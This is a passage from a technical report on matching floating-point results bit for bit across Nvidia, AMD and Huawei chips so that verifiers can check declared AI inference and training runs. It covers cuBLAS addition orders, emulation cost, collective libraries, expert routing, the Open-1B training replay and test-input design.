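$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001$$

Yet they found, as did Khattak and Mikaitis, that the two chips' tensor cores use the same arithmetic. When one product is 65,504, both discard anything smaller than $2^{-9}$ (about 0.00195), so both should drop the small products and return 0 if they add all four products in one step. The A100's answer probably came from a kernel that grouped the terms differently or didn't use the tensor cores.

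### Recovering the order inside cuBLAS

Yang and colleagues recovered cuBLAS's orders of addition much more completely. They inferred them from the library's behaviour, then wrote Triton kernels that return the same bits as cuBLAS.

Their main tool is a row of numbers that are all zero except three: 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny $r = 2^{-15}$. If the kernel adds $r$ to a total that already contains 1,024, or adds 1,024 to a total that contains $r$, rounding removes $r$. If the two large numbers cancel in a separate partial sum, $r$ remains in the result.

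For a sum of 576 products on a GB300, they put $r$ at position 0 and moved the two large numbers along the row as an adjacent pair. The output was 0 until the pair reached positions 192 and 193, when $r$ appeared. $r$ vanished again only when the pair occupied positions 383 and 384, where it must have straddled a boundary, with one large number in each part. cuBLAS had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192.

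Repeating this for every matrix size would never end, but cuBLAS chooses from a finite set of methods. Yang and colleagues therefore made one table for each GPU generation and each major version of the library. They tested the rebuilt kernels on random matrix sizes:

| GPU | Format | Sizes tested | Comparisons that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | FP16 | 110,813 | 99.95% |
| GB300 | FP8 | 42,793 | 99.93% |
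| GB200 | FP16 and FP8 | 626,522 | 99.81% |
| H100 | FP16 and FP8 | 648,720 | 99.82% |

They trace all the mismatches to a bug in cuBLAS. In one case, the library splits a sum of 8,648 products among nine groups of threads, which work in steps of 64 products. The sum contains 135 whole steps, so each group gets 15, and no group adds the last eight products. If every product is 1, cuBLAS returns 8,640 instead of 8,648.

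An honest prover whose software triggers this bug will declare a wrong total, so an emulator has to reproduce the error. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't run the faulty code, but a prover's custom software might.

The rebuilt kernels run on Nvidia's tensor cores, so a verifier without Nvidia chips cannot use them. The tables are more widely useful, because a CPU emulator could combine them with a model of the tensor core. They also cover nvjet kernels on the H100, which might close the gap in Cankaya's emulator.

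### How much the verifier has to check

If a fraction $p$ of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks $k$ records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, the probability that it misses every false record is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 0.04, so it finds at least one with probability 0.96. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. Catching a prover that falsifies 0.01% of its records with the same probability takes 32,000 checks.

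Cankaya proposes to draw the 3,200 requests as 50 batches of 64, but the formula then holds only if the false records are scattered across batches. A prover that completely falsified 0.1% of its batches would escape 50 checks about 95% of the time. Drawing each request from a different batch would be safer. For a dense model, this should take no more computation, because the recorded batch size determines the order of additions and the emulator can skip the other 63 requests. A mixture-of-experts model might need more information, since the other requests affect how many tokens reach each expert.

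To estimate the cost, Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and requests of 6,000 tokens, close to the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the sample requires

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 3{,}200 \times 6{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. That is about one part in 100,000 of what OpenRouter's entire daily traffic would take with such a model. The estimate uses a 192-core AMD server processor with a peak speed of 27 trillion operations per second. At 60% of that speed, three processors could finish the sample in a day. Cankaya adds that emulation probably requires at least ten times as many.

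| Daily sample | Processors at 60% of peak speed | With the tenfold allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens | 3 | 27 |
| 32,000 requests of 6,000 tokens | 27 | 274 |
| 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens | 457 | 4,570 |

Cankaya gives about 275 processors for the largest sample before the allowance, assuming they run at peak speed. The formula also leaves out attention's own matrix multiplications, which would add a lot of computation at 100,000 tokens unless the model uses a less computationally intensive form of attention.

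The tenfold allowance is a guess, and Hawkeye's timings suggest it may be too low. Hawkeye took 41–53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, or about 3 billion operations per second. If it used only one core, 192 similar cores would reach about a third of the speed the allowance implies, and the smallest sample would need around 80 processors. If it used the whole chip, the sample would need about 15,000 of them. Badash and colleagues describe Hawkeye as a baseline they have not yet optimised.

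*Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes an expert who put the overhead at 10,000 times the original computation. At that rate, the smallest sample would need about 27,000 server processors. The estimate may assume a simulation that reproduces more of the chip's behavior than its rounding. Timing an emulation of a complete model would settle much of this uncertainty.

### An Nvidia prover and a Huawei-only verifier

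A Chinese verifier with only Huawei hardware could check work that an American prover ran on H100s by running the emulator on ordinary processors. The machine that Xue and colleagues used to test the Ascend 910A has a host with 192 ARM cores, and Hawkeye already runs on Apple's M4 Pro, which is also an ARM chip. The emulator uses only integer operations, table lookups and standard floating-point operations for its arithmetic, so its results shouldn't depend on who made the processor. The emulator would need recompiling and testing, but no new research on Huawei's chips.

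Ascend chips would be harder to use. *AscendFHE* (2026) reports that the Cube on the Ascend 910B3 multiplies INT8 numbers and adds the products in 32-bit integers, while separate Vector cores handle elementwise arithmetic. A tensor core drops low bits from individual products before it adds them. The Cube can't reproduce that step because it returns only the finished sum. The Vector cores would have to line up and truncate the products instead, and they exchange data with the Cube only through the chip's main memory.

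The verifier would also briefly need Nvidia chips to check the published profiles and to build the function tables and the cuBLAS catalogue. A few H200s would be enough for Hopper. If Nvidia doesn't sell a chip in China, the prover might have to supply a sample. The prover would gain little by rigging it, because a wrong profile would make the prover's honest work fail the check.

### An Ascend prover

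An American verifier who wants to check work from an Ascend data centre has much more left to do. The published measurements of matrix units don't cover the Cube. According to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026), the Cube in the Ascend 910B accepts FP16, BF16 and FP32 as well as integers. Each floating-point format might round differently. The emulator would also need models of the Vector unit's functions, the order of additions in Huawei's libraries and the changes its compiler makes.

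The test inputs in *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* work for GPUs with different designs, so they are a reasonable place to start. But Khattak and Mikaitis needed 43 rounds of verification to cover the formats on 11 Nvidia GPUs, and they call full automation an open problem.

All of this requires a sample chip and a way to run single instructions on it. Khattak and colleagues had no sample of AMD's CDNA 4. For Ascend, an American verifier would probably also need a legal waiver, because the US has warned against using the chips. If the prover ran its model in INT8, the verifier would not have to model the Cube's rounding, since integer sums are exact, but would still have to model the remaining floating-point steps.

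An AMD prover falls between these two cases. The software from Khattak and colleagues includes matrix-unit models for the MI100 through the MI300X, and Cankaya expects the rest of the method to carry over, but someone would still have to build the function tables and recover the order of additions in AMD's libraries. Work on a Google TPU would have to start with the matrix unit, as it would for Ascend.

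### What the prover has to disclose

The prover has to disclose everything that makes its runs repeatable, including the exact weights, the software versions and the batch size at every step. A verifier with the same hardware could then install the same software and run it, but someone writing an emulator also needs to know how each kernel orders its additions, where it converts between number formats and which operations the compiler has fused. For custom kernels, that means seeing the source code or the compiled program, which AI companies may consider a trade secret.

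The prover doesn't need to store all of its intermediate results. Cankaya suggests keeping a short digital fingerprint of the last layer's output for the last token of a long sequence, because that output depends on nearly everything the model computed before it.

Emulation lets the verifier detect changes that an approximate rerun would miss. Cankaya reran work from one type of Nvidia GPU on another without emulation and measured how much the outputs changed when the settings differed from those declared. The table gives that change as a multiple of the ordinary difference between the two GPUs. A value near 1 means the verifier couldn't detect the change.

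| Undeclared change | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Different 4-bit quantization method | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Different attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Different batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Different kernel for the same quantized weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Matrices divided among a different number of GPUs | 0.90 | not given |

An exact emulator has no such background difference, so it can detect any change that alters a bit, but some changes alter none. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting prefill above about 4,000 tokens, and the average OpenRouter prompt has about 5,400. Undeclared requests that run alongside such a prompt might therefore be undetectable until the model starts generating its answer.

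### When drivers or libraries change

The matrix unit and the function tables belong to the chip and stay the same when the prover updates its software. The rest of the emulator may need revising:

| Change | What the verifier has to redo |
|---|---|
| New chip generation | Probe a sample chip, then rebuild the tables and the catalogue |
| New version of cuBLAS | Rebuild the catalogue and look for new orders of addition |
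| New version of PyTorch or the attention kernel | Check the order of every sum outside cuBLAS |
| New compiler | Check which operations it fuses |
| New driver | Rerun the tests, even if the prover's code is the same |
| New model | Add its matrix sizes and any new operations |

Drivers matter because, as Yang and colleagues note, some programs ship without finished machine code and the driver compiles them when they load. Library updates can also have effects that are hard to predict. On the GB300, they found that the cuBLAS bug affected 309 of 12,282 matrix sizes in one version and 193 in a later one, with no sizes in common.

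Updates to the math library on the verifier's machine can also cause mismatches, so an emulator should contain its own copy of every math function.

An agreement could require the prover to announce updates in advance and supply the new software for testing. Both sides would also need to keep old versions for as long as the verifier may sample old records, because a record made under one version of cuBLAS may not match the output of an emulator built for the next version.

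## Extending the match to clusters, generated text and training

Two chips that return identical bits for every operation can still produce different results on a whole workload. Large models run on many chips, which have to add up their partial results. When a model generates text, each token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can change all the tokens after it. In training, a difference in one step carries over into the weights for every later step.

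### Dividing a model among chips

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the three usual ways to run a model on several GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU holds the whole model and handles part of the batch. For inference, this only changes the batch size, so batch-invariant kernels are enough to keep the results the same. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its finished results to the next GPU, so no sum changes. Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrix inside each layer, which can split the sums across GPUs.

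There are two ways to cut a weight matrix $W$ among $C$ GPUs. If each GPU gets some of the columns, it computes complete sums for some of the outputs, and the GPUs only have to put their results side by side:

$$XW = [\,XW_1 \;\; XW_2 \;\; \cdots \;\; XW_C\,]$$

If each GPU gets some of the rows, it has only a part of every sum, and the GPUs have to add their parts together:

$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i$$

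vLLM alternates the two. It cuts the first matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts by columns and the last ones by rows, because the column cut leaves the numbers already divided in the way the row cut needs. Each transformer block therefore contains two sums that run across GPUs.

Suppose one of these sums consists of $2^{24}$ followed by seven ones. Each GPU adds its share in FP32 from left to right, and the GPUs then add their totals in order:

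| GPUs | Total on each GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{24}$ | $2^{24}$ |
| 2 | $2^{24}$, 4 | $2^{24}+4$ |
| 4 | $2^{24}$, 2, 2, 2 | $2^{24}+6$ |
| 8 | $2^{24}$ and seven ones | $2^{24}$ |

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on whole answers by running Qwen3-8B on a set of competition mathematics problems with 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, using the same random seed each time. In ordinary BF16, the model gave 12 different answers to every problem. With batch-invariant kernels, it still gave about eight per problem.

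Their remedy, Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, adds the numbers in one balanced tree that extends across the GPUs. Each GPU sums one branch, and the GPUs then combine these sums in the tree's order. In the example above, the tree gives $2^{24}+6$ on one, two, four or eight GPUs. When the method was combined with batch-invariant kernels, each of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave only one answer to each problem, and the five highest token probabilities matched exactly. On four Nvidia H20s, the combination increased running time by 22–63%.

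The test was repeated on two types of Nvidia GPU, but the answers were counted separately for each type. The kernels still use tensor cores, so an AMD GPU that added numbers in the same tree order would return different bits unless the kernels on both vendors' GPUs also did the additions in ordinary FP32 circuits or made them exact.

AI companies have their own reason to want this kind of match. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another updates the weights, often on a different number of GPUs. If the two compute different probabilities for the same text, training becomes less stable. With the tree kernels, the two programs agreed exactly, and a small model reached 73% on school mathematics problems, compared with 60% in ordinary BF16. This was a single small experiment. *DeepSeek-V4* also says its deterministic kernels are meant to make training and inference agree.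 A company that already computes in a fixed order would give up less under a verification agreement.

### How collective libraries order additions

Chips exchange and combine data through operations called collectives. An all-reduce adds the chips' numbers and gives every chip the total. A reduce-scatter also adds them but gives each chip only one slice of the result. Nvidia's library for these operations is NCCL, AMD's is RCCL and Huawei's is HCCL.

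Several algorithms can carry out the same all-reduce. A ring splits the data into one segment per chip and passes each segment from chip to chip, with every chip adding its own values. Each segment starts at a different chip, so with partial sums $p_1$ to $p_4$ on four chips, one segment might get $((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4$ and the next $((p_2+p_3)+p_4)+p_1$. In recursive doubling, chips first add in pairs and then the pairs add their totals, which gives $(p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)$ everywhere.

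A ring can therefore undo batch invariance, because the order in which it adds a number depends on that number's position in the data, and a larger batch can move a request's numbers into another segment.

Donaghy and colleagues report that the order in which NCCL adds numbers depends on the number of GPUs and on the algorithm and data channels it selects for the network. When they added the same numbers on a single device, the result differed from NCCL's by a relative error of about $10^{-11}$. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart in relative terms, so this figure is presumably an average over many results, most of which matched.

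AMD's training software, Primus, has a deterministic mode that always uses the ring algorithm. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* warns that full determinism generally also requires the same number of GPUs, the same division of work and the same library versions. It recommends the mode for debugging and validation, not for production.

HCCL normally chooses its algorithm based on the type of product, the amount of data and the number of servers, according to Huawei's *HCCL_ALGO*. Determinism is off by default, but Huawei's *HCCL_DETERMINISTIC* describes two settings that enable it. With "true", repeated runs on the same hardware give the same output. With "strict", HCCL also keeps one reduction order throughout the data. That probably means the chips' values are combined in the same order at every position in the data, unlike in a ring, which would explain why Huawei recommends "strict"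 for inference. "Strict" is slower and requires the same number of chips in every server. On the newer of the two server generations that support it, it covers only sums and needs at least three chips.

These settings make one vendor's runs repeatable, but they don't give the other vendor an order of addition to copy. Huawei's page doesn't specify which order "strict" uses. Two vendors would have to agree on an order and on the number format in which chips send their partial totals, and write their own collectives. If the totals are exact integers with a shared scale, as in CertiSum, the choice of algorithm doesn't change the result.

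A slower collective can considerably delay work on large clusters, which spend much of their time communicating. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, breaks down the time for one step of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Communication took 52% of the chips' working time. The group of collectives that includes all-reduce and reduce-scatter took 25% of the working time, and the rest of the communication was mostly operations that move data without summing it. If a fixed order doubled the time for that group, the step would take at most about a quarter longer.

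### Replaying a cluster's sum on one chip

A verifier can repeat a cluster's additions on a single chip. The chip computes each partial sum in turn and must combine them in the order that the cluster used.

Donaghy and colleagues designed their collectives for this. On their cluster of six servers with eight H100s each, they replaced NCCL's reduce-scatter within each server with two steps. The GPUs first exchange the pieces they need, which involves no arithmetic, and each GPU then adds the pieces it received in ascending order of GPU number. A single chip can repeat this by adding the same pieces to a running total in the same order.

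Between servers, the cluster uses recursive doubling. With server totals $r_0$ to $r_5$, the order is

$$\big((r_0+r_1)+(r_2+r_3)\big)+(r_4+r_5)$$

If $r_0 = 2^{24}$ and the others are 1, this gives $2^{24}+4$, whereas adding from left to right gives $2^{24}$. The replay program computes one server total at a time and combines two groups as soon as they contain the same number of servers. It adds $r_0$ and $r_1$, keeps $r_2$ until it has computed $r_3$, adds those two, and then adds the two pairs. For eight servers, it needs to keep at most four totals at once, and it can store the idle ones on disk.

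When the number of servers isn't a power of two, some groups are left over. Donaghy and colleagues' pseudocode starts with the smallest leftover group, but in their text it starts with the largest. With six servers there are two leftover groups, so both orders give the same bits. With seven there are three, so the bits can differ, and someone writing an independent replay program would have to check the published code for the order.

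Even averaging can cause a mismatch. A CPU divides by 6 and rounds correctly, while Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, and the results can differ by one ULP. The cluster and the replay program therefore multiply by the same stored constant.

### How one token flips

A language model that always picks the highest logit turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no choice. Suppose two chips reach the same point in an answer with these logits for the two leading tokens:

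| Token | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | 21.40 | 21.38 |
| "therefore" | 21.37 | 21.42 |

Suppose the logit for "so" is 0.03 higher than the logit for "therefore" on chip A, but 0.04 lower on chip B. This shift of 0.07 is larger than the lead on chip A, so the two chips produce different tokens. Each chip's token becomes part of its input for the next step. The chips are then processing different inputs, and comparing their later logits position by position no longer measures rounding.

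Cooper and colleagues measured both the lead and the shift on three Nvidia GPUs. The median lead was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1. Below that level, the chance that the lead is smaller than $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift changes the token only if it favours the runner-up, which happens about half the time. For a shift of size $\Delta$ and an answer of $L$ tokens, this gives

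$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\Delta, \qquad P(\text{at least one flip}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

Taking $\rho = 0.1$ and treating every shift as if it had the typical size gives a rough idea of the risk:

| Arithmetic | Typical shift | Chance of a flip per token | Chance of a flip within 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 0.063 | 0.3% | 96% |
| FP32 with each GPU's standard kernels | 0.00002 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

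Cooper and colleagues used the full range of shifts instead of one typical value. In the median case, the predicted share of differing answers was 1.5 times the measured share.

At the first token that differed between GPUs in BF16, the median lead was 0.125. This equals the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so many of these differences probably occur when rounding creates or breaks a tie. Ties can also happen in FP32. The one answer that still differed under ReproFuse did so because the H100 had an exact tie where the A100 and L40S had a lead of 0.0000038.

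### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models make similar choices inside the network. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the router picks two experts, and the candidates for second place, A and B, score 0.2001 and 0.2000 on one chip but 0.2000 and 0.2001 on the other. Each score changes by only 0.0001, but the token goes through B instead of A. The two experts have different weights, so the layer's output, which feeds the next layer, can differ in its leading digits.

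A model makes these choices far more often than it chooses a token. With 50 such layers, it makes 50 selections for each token it processes, including every token in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the mismatch between training and inference programs as much more severe in mixture-of-experts models for this reason. A tolerance for small differences wouldn't help an honest prover whose token went to a different expert.

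DeepSeek-V4 avoids the problem in its first few layers, where a fixed function of the token's ID number selects the experts. Two chips that process the same token can't disagree there. In later layers, the score of each expert is

$$\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{x})}$$

where $x$ is the router's output for that expert. The two sides would have to match the matrix multiplication that produces $x$ and also agree on versions of the exponential, logarithm and square root. They would need a rule for tied scores and a fixed order for adding the selected experts' outputs.

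AMD's experience suggests that this is hard even on one vendor's chips. Its example scripts for mixture-of-experts models turn off deterministic mode because it disables fast kernels that the scripts depend on. AMD got identical losses from two runs of a cut-down, eight-layer DeepSeek-V4 on MI355X GPUs only after turning off many optimized kernels. The test also forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, so it probably doesn't cover the near-ties that a trained router would produce.

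### What the sampler has to fix

The sampler is the part of the program that turns logits into a token. Most services draw a token at random according to the probabilities instead of always picking the one with the highest logit. One method draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. Near-ties can happen here too, when the number drawn is very close to one of the running totals. If the draw is 0.6 and the first token has a probability of 0.6000001 on one chip and 0.5999999 on the other, the first chip picks that token and the second chip moves on to the next.

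Identical logits remove most of the difficulty, but the parties still have to agree on these points:

- the complete prompt, including text that the software adds without showing it to the user
- the number format of the logits, and the order in which the sampler applies the temperature, any penalty for repeated tokens and any cut-off for unlikely tokens
- the order of tokens in the list and of the additions that produce the running total
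- which token wins a tie (the software that Cooper and colleagues used picks the one with the lower ID number)
- the random number for each position, computed from a shared seed, the request's number and the token's position
- when the model stops

A difference in prompts can look like a hardware fault. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a set of Cooper and colleagues' test runs continued past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of answers differ between GPUs. These differences disappeared when they kept the date constant.

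A server may not have to generate all its text with slow kernels. According to Cooper and colleagues, *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens quickly with ordinary kernels and periodically recomputes them with a fixed batch shape. If the results differ, it regenerates the text. The system guarantees a match only on one GPU architecture. The same idea might reduce the computing time needed to match outputs between vendors if the recomputation used kernels that give the same bits on both vendors' chips, because it handles many tokens at once.

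### Open-1B

Training is the hardest workload to match because differences build up over many steps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that training is extremely sensitive to single-bit changes. Open-1B, a language model that Gensyn published in September 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to let outsiders repeat a training run exactly. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s, in 80,957 steps over 29.5 days.

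All of the model's arithmetic goes through RepOps. Most of the matrix multiplications use INT8, in both the forward and backward passes, so those sums are exact on any chip. In one part of attention's backward pass, the kernel sums gradients in 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which behave like integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result there either. The model uses no dropout.

#### A fixed order for the data

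A replay has to process the same tokens in the same order as the cluster. Data loaders usually give each GPU its own random numbers and share of the files, so the order changes with the number of GPUs. Open-1B's loader instead defines one stream that depends only on the seed and the list of files. One random generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code, a second shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The loader joins the documents and cuts the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens.

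The GPUs divide the stream only after this. With 48 GPUs, GPU number $r$ takes every window whose number leaves remainder $r$ when divided by 48. For most of the run, a step used 1,152 windows, or 24 per GPU, and each GPU processed them four at a time in six small batches.

Using a different number of GPUs would change which gradients each GPU adds together first, even though the data order would stay the same. An auditor therefore also has to know the number and arrangement of GPUs in the original run.

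#### Replaying one step

An auditor with a single device does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. Load a published checkpoint and the position in the data stream.
2. For the first GPU, run the forward and backward passes on its six small batches and add up the gradients, each multiplied by 1/6.
3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that server, add each result to a running total in order, and multiply the total by 1/8.
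4. Repeat this for the other five servers, combining their totals in the tree order described above, and multiply by 1/6.
5. Update the weights and compare the hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the published one.

Eight H100s process about 42,100 tokens per second with this software, so one should need about 15 minutes for a step of 4.7 million tokens. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years. Gensyn therefore proposes to divide the audit among many people, each checking some of the steps. It published checkpoints only every 100 steps, so checking a step just before the next checkpoint presumably means replaying nearly 100 steps, which would take one H100 about a day.

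#### What the hashes prove

At every step, Gensyn's software computed a hash of each GPU's share of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart from a checkpoint repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the originals. This is good evidence that the cluster could repeat its own results, but it doesn't show whether other hardware would match them.

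Gensyn also writes that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. The hash proves this only once someone has replayed the steps. Until then, it commits Gensyn to one account of the training, which could still be false. Checking a random sample of steps would probably catch widespread cheating, but it could easily miss one altered step among 80,957.

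If a second party repeats the entire run and gets a different final hash, the two sides can use binary search to find the first step that differs. They compare hashes at the middle step, then do the same within the half where the disagreement began, until one step remains. For 80,957 steps, this takes 17 comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues use this kind of search, and Gensyn's Verde protocol goes on to find the first operation that differs within the step, so a referee has to recompute only that operation.

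#### What it cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch on the same model and data. The table gives thousands of tokens per second, without hashing:

| Servers (8 H100s each) | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, INT8 | Slowdown, BF16 | Slowdown, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4 times | 6.5 times |
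| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8 times | 5.2 times |

The slowdown shrank with more servers mainly because the cluster's slow network delayed PyTorch more than RepOps. For a cluster with a fast network, the single-server figures are probably a better guide to the slowdown.

Hashing added about six seconds to every step, or 21% of the total time on six servers. It reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The hashing ran on the servers' CPUs, and Gensyn expects that moving it to the GPUs will remove nearly all of the delay.

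The fixed-order all-reduce between servers was also slower than NCCL's, especially when the number of servers wasn't a power of two:

| Servers | Fixed order | NCCL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 548 ms | 485 ms | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1,218 ms | 767 ms | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2,824 ms | 798 ms | 3.54 |

Gensyn chose INT8 because it made the reproducible version faster, but it also made the model worse. The model's final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained in BF16 with PyTorch, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average. The curve that Donaghy and colleagues fitted to their results suggests that closing this gap would take around five times as many tokens, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. RepOps in BF16 should avoid most of the gap, but with the larger slowdown.

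INT8 also made training unstable. In early tests, the scale factors of the quantized weights drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights, so Gensyn had to recompute the factors at every step. The standard remedy, rounding numbers up or down at random, would have required another reproducible random number generator.

#### Who can audit it

The audit software runs on the same hardware as RepOps: Nvidia and Apple GPUs, and x86 and ARM CPUs. AMD GPUs, TPUs and Ascend processors are not listed as supported. A verifier who trusts only Chinese hardware might still be able to use ARM CPUs, but the audit would be slow. A typical step takes about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, so a processor that managed a trillion useful operations per second would need about 14 hours.

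CertiSum's matching runs on AMD and Nvidia chips lasted only 200 steps, about a 400th of the length of Open-1B's.

Donaghy and colleagues all work for Gensyn, which has released the model's training code, data and audit software but keeps RepOps proprietary. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method because it markets the inference product that Ortega and colleagues describe. No outside group appears to have published an audit of Open-1B, so the claim that its steps match across all the listed hardware still depends on Gensyn's account.

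## Testing for a match and setting the pass criterion

An outside group checking Gensyn's claims about Open-1B, or any other claim of bitwise reproducibility, would have to decide which numbers to compare, which inputs to run and what to conclude from a mismatch. If an exact match can't be achieved, the group and whoever made the claim would also have to agree on how large a difference to accept.

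### What to compare

Comparing generated text is the easiest test and the least sensitive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check a model's outputs when two runs can't match exactly, found that a model with a small undeclared change often picks the same token as the declared model more than 95% of the time. At a 95% match rate, a 20-token answer would match completely about a third of the time, if tokens are treated as independent.

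Comparing logits can reveal a difference even when the chosen token is the same. A model with 150,000 possible tokens produces about 600 kilobytes of FP32 logits at each position, so the parties would normally exchange a hash of them instead. Cankaya notes that vLLM's public interface returns only log-probabilities. In exact arithmetic, those stay the same if every logit shifts by the same amount.

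Cankaya suggests hashing the last layer's output for the last token, which covers most of the forward pass in a few bytes but misses some errors. Later tokens use earlier ones only through their keys and values, so the last token's output doesn't depend on the last layer's feed-forward results for earlier tokens. An error confined to those results wouldn't change the hash, and neither would an error in the final matrix multiplication or in the sampler.

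Differences can also disappear before they reach the hash. On an H100 with a 256-token prompt, Cankaya compared two kernel libraries and found that 0.47% of values differed after the last feed-forward multiplication, but only 0.09% differed after the model added the block's input and rounded to BF16. Some functions also remove differences. ReLU, which is common in image-recognition networks, turns every negative number into zero, so −0.0001 and −0.0002 both become zero.

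During development, engineers should compare the result of every operation in FP32, before any rounding to BF16. Cankaya's emulator tests checked both the FP32 sums and the rounded values. Once the implementations match at that level, a hash is enough for routine checks. The parties have to agree on the order and format of the bytes they hash, and on a single bit pattern for zero, because floating-point +0 and −0 compare as equal but have different bits.

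### Choosing test inputs

Ordinary inputs can miss a real difference between two chips, because rounding to BF16 nearly always hides a gap of one FP32 ULP. A constructed input can expose it every time. Start with a running sum of $1+2^{-8}$, exactly halfway between the BF16 numbers 1 and $1+2^{-7}$, and add four products of $2^{-25}$. According to the published models, the two chips return:

| Chip | FP32 sum | After rounding to BF16 |
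|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1+2^{-8}$ | 1 |
| H100 | $1+2^{-8}+2^{-23}$ | 1.0078125 |

A good test set contains inputs designed to expose each kind of difference:

| Input | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Two large numbers that cancel, plus a tiny one | A different order of additions |
| All ones | Missing or repeated terms |
| Sums at or next to a midpoint | Different rounding, or a different number of bits kept |
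| Numbers of widely varying size | Differences that similar-sized numbers would hide |
| Subnormals, zeros, infinities and NaNs | Different handling of special values |
| Lengths that don't divide evenly into tiles | Errors in the last, partly filled tile |
| Batch sizes on either side of a kernel's switching point | A change of kernel |
| Nearly tied tokens or experts | Different rules for ties |

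The output format can also make a correct result look wrong. When Yang and colleagues used matrices of ones to demonstrate the cuBLAS bug that drops terms, they had to request FP32 outputs. FP16 numbers near 57,600 are 32 apart, so a complete sum of 57,616 rounds to 57,600 and looks as if 16 terms were missing.

A test that has never failed on a known error gives little reassurance when it passes, so they also included a deliberately broken kernel that added its partial sums backwards. The comparisons detected the error.

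#### Inputs that change the predicted label

Comparing predicted labels on ordinary inputs can miss many numerical differences. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran small image classifiers on 75 hardware set-ups, 64 with AMD or Intel CPUs and 11 with Nvidia GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities across these set-ups, but the predicted label rarely changed.

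Part of the variation came from the software, TensorFlow 2.5, which timed several algorithms on each GPU before the first run and chose the fastest. Small differences in timing could change which algorithm it chose. On one P100, 33 runs on the same input gave four different results.

In 2021, Schlögl and colleagues searched for synthetic inputs that fall between the decision boundaries of two processors, so that the predicted label depends on which processor runs the model. One way to find such an input is to start with two images that get different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them, keeping the half in which the label changes. If the gap between the two labels' scores shrinks in proportion to the distance, 20 halvings reduce a gap of 10 to about 0.00001.

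A prompt consists of whole tokens, so a tester can't halve the distance between two prompts in the same way, but can search ordinary text for near-ties. By Cooper and colleagues' figures, about one position in 100,000 has a lead below 0.0001, so a million positions should contain roughly ten of them.

### Comparing compiled kernels without running them

Tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. The two programs by Yang and colleagues that compare kernels from their assembly code, known as static checkers, don't have this limit, and neither does Vosti's proof. One checker reads Nvidia's PTX assembly language and the other reads AMD's GCN. Each works in five steps:

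1. It follows the program for one thread, with the thread's number left as a symbol $t$, and records the formula behind each register's contents.
2. It writes memory addresses in a standard form, so that $16t+4$ and $4(4t+1)$ count as the same location.
3. It builds the dependence tree of each output, including where each rounding happens.
4. It sorts the two inputs of every addition, so that equivalent trees look the same.
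5. It reduces each tree to a short signature and compares the signatures.

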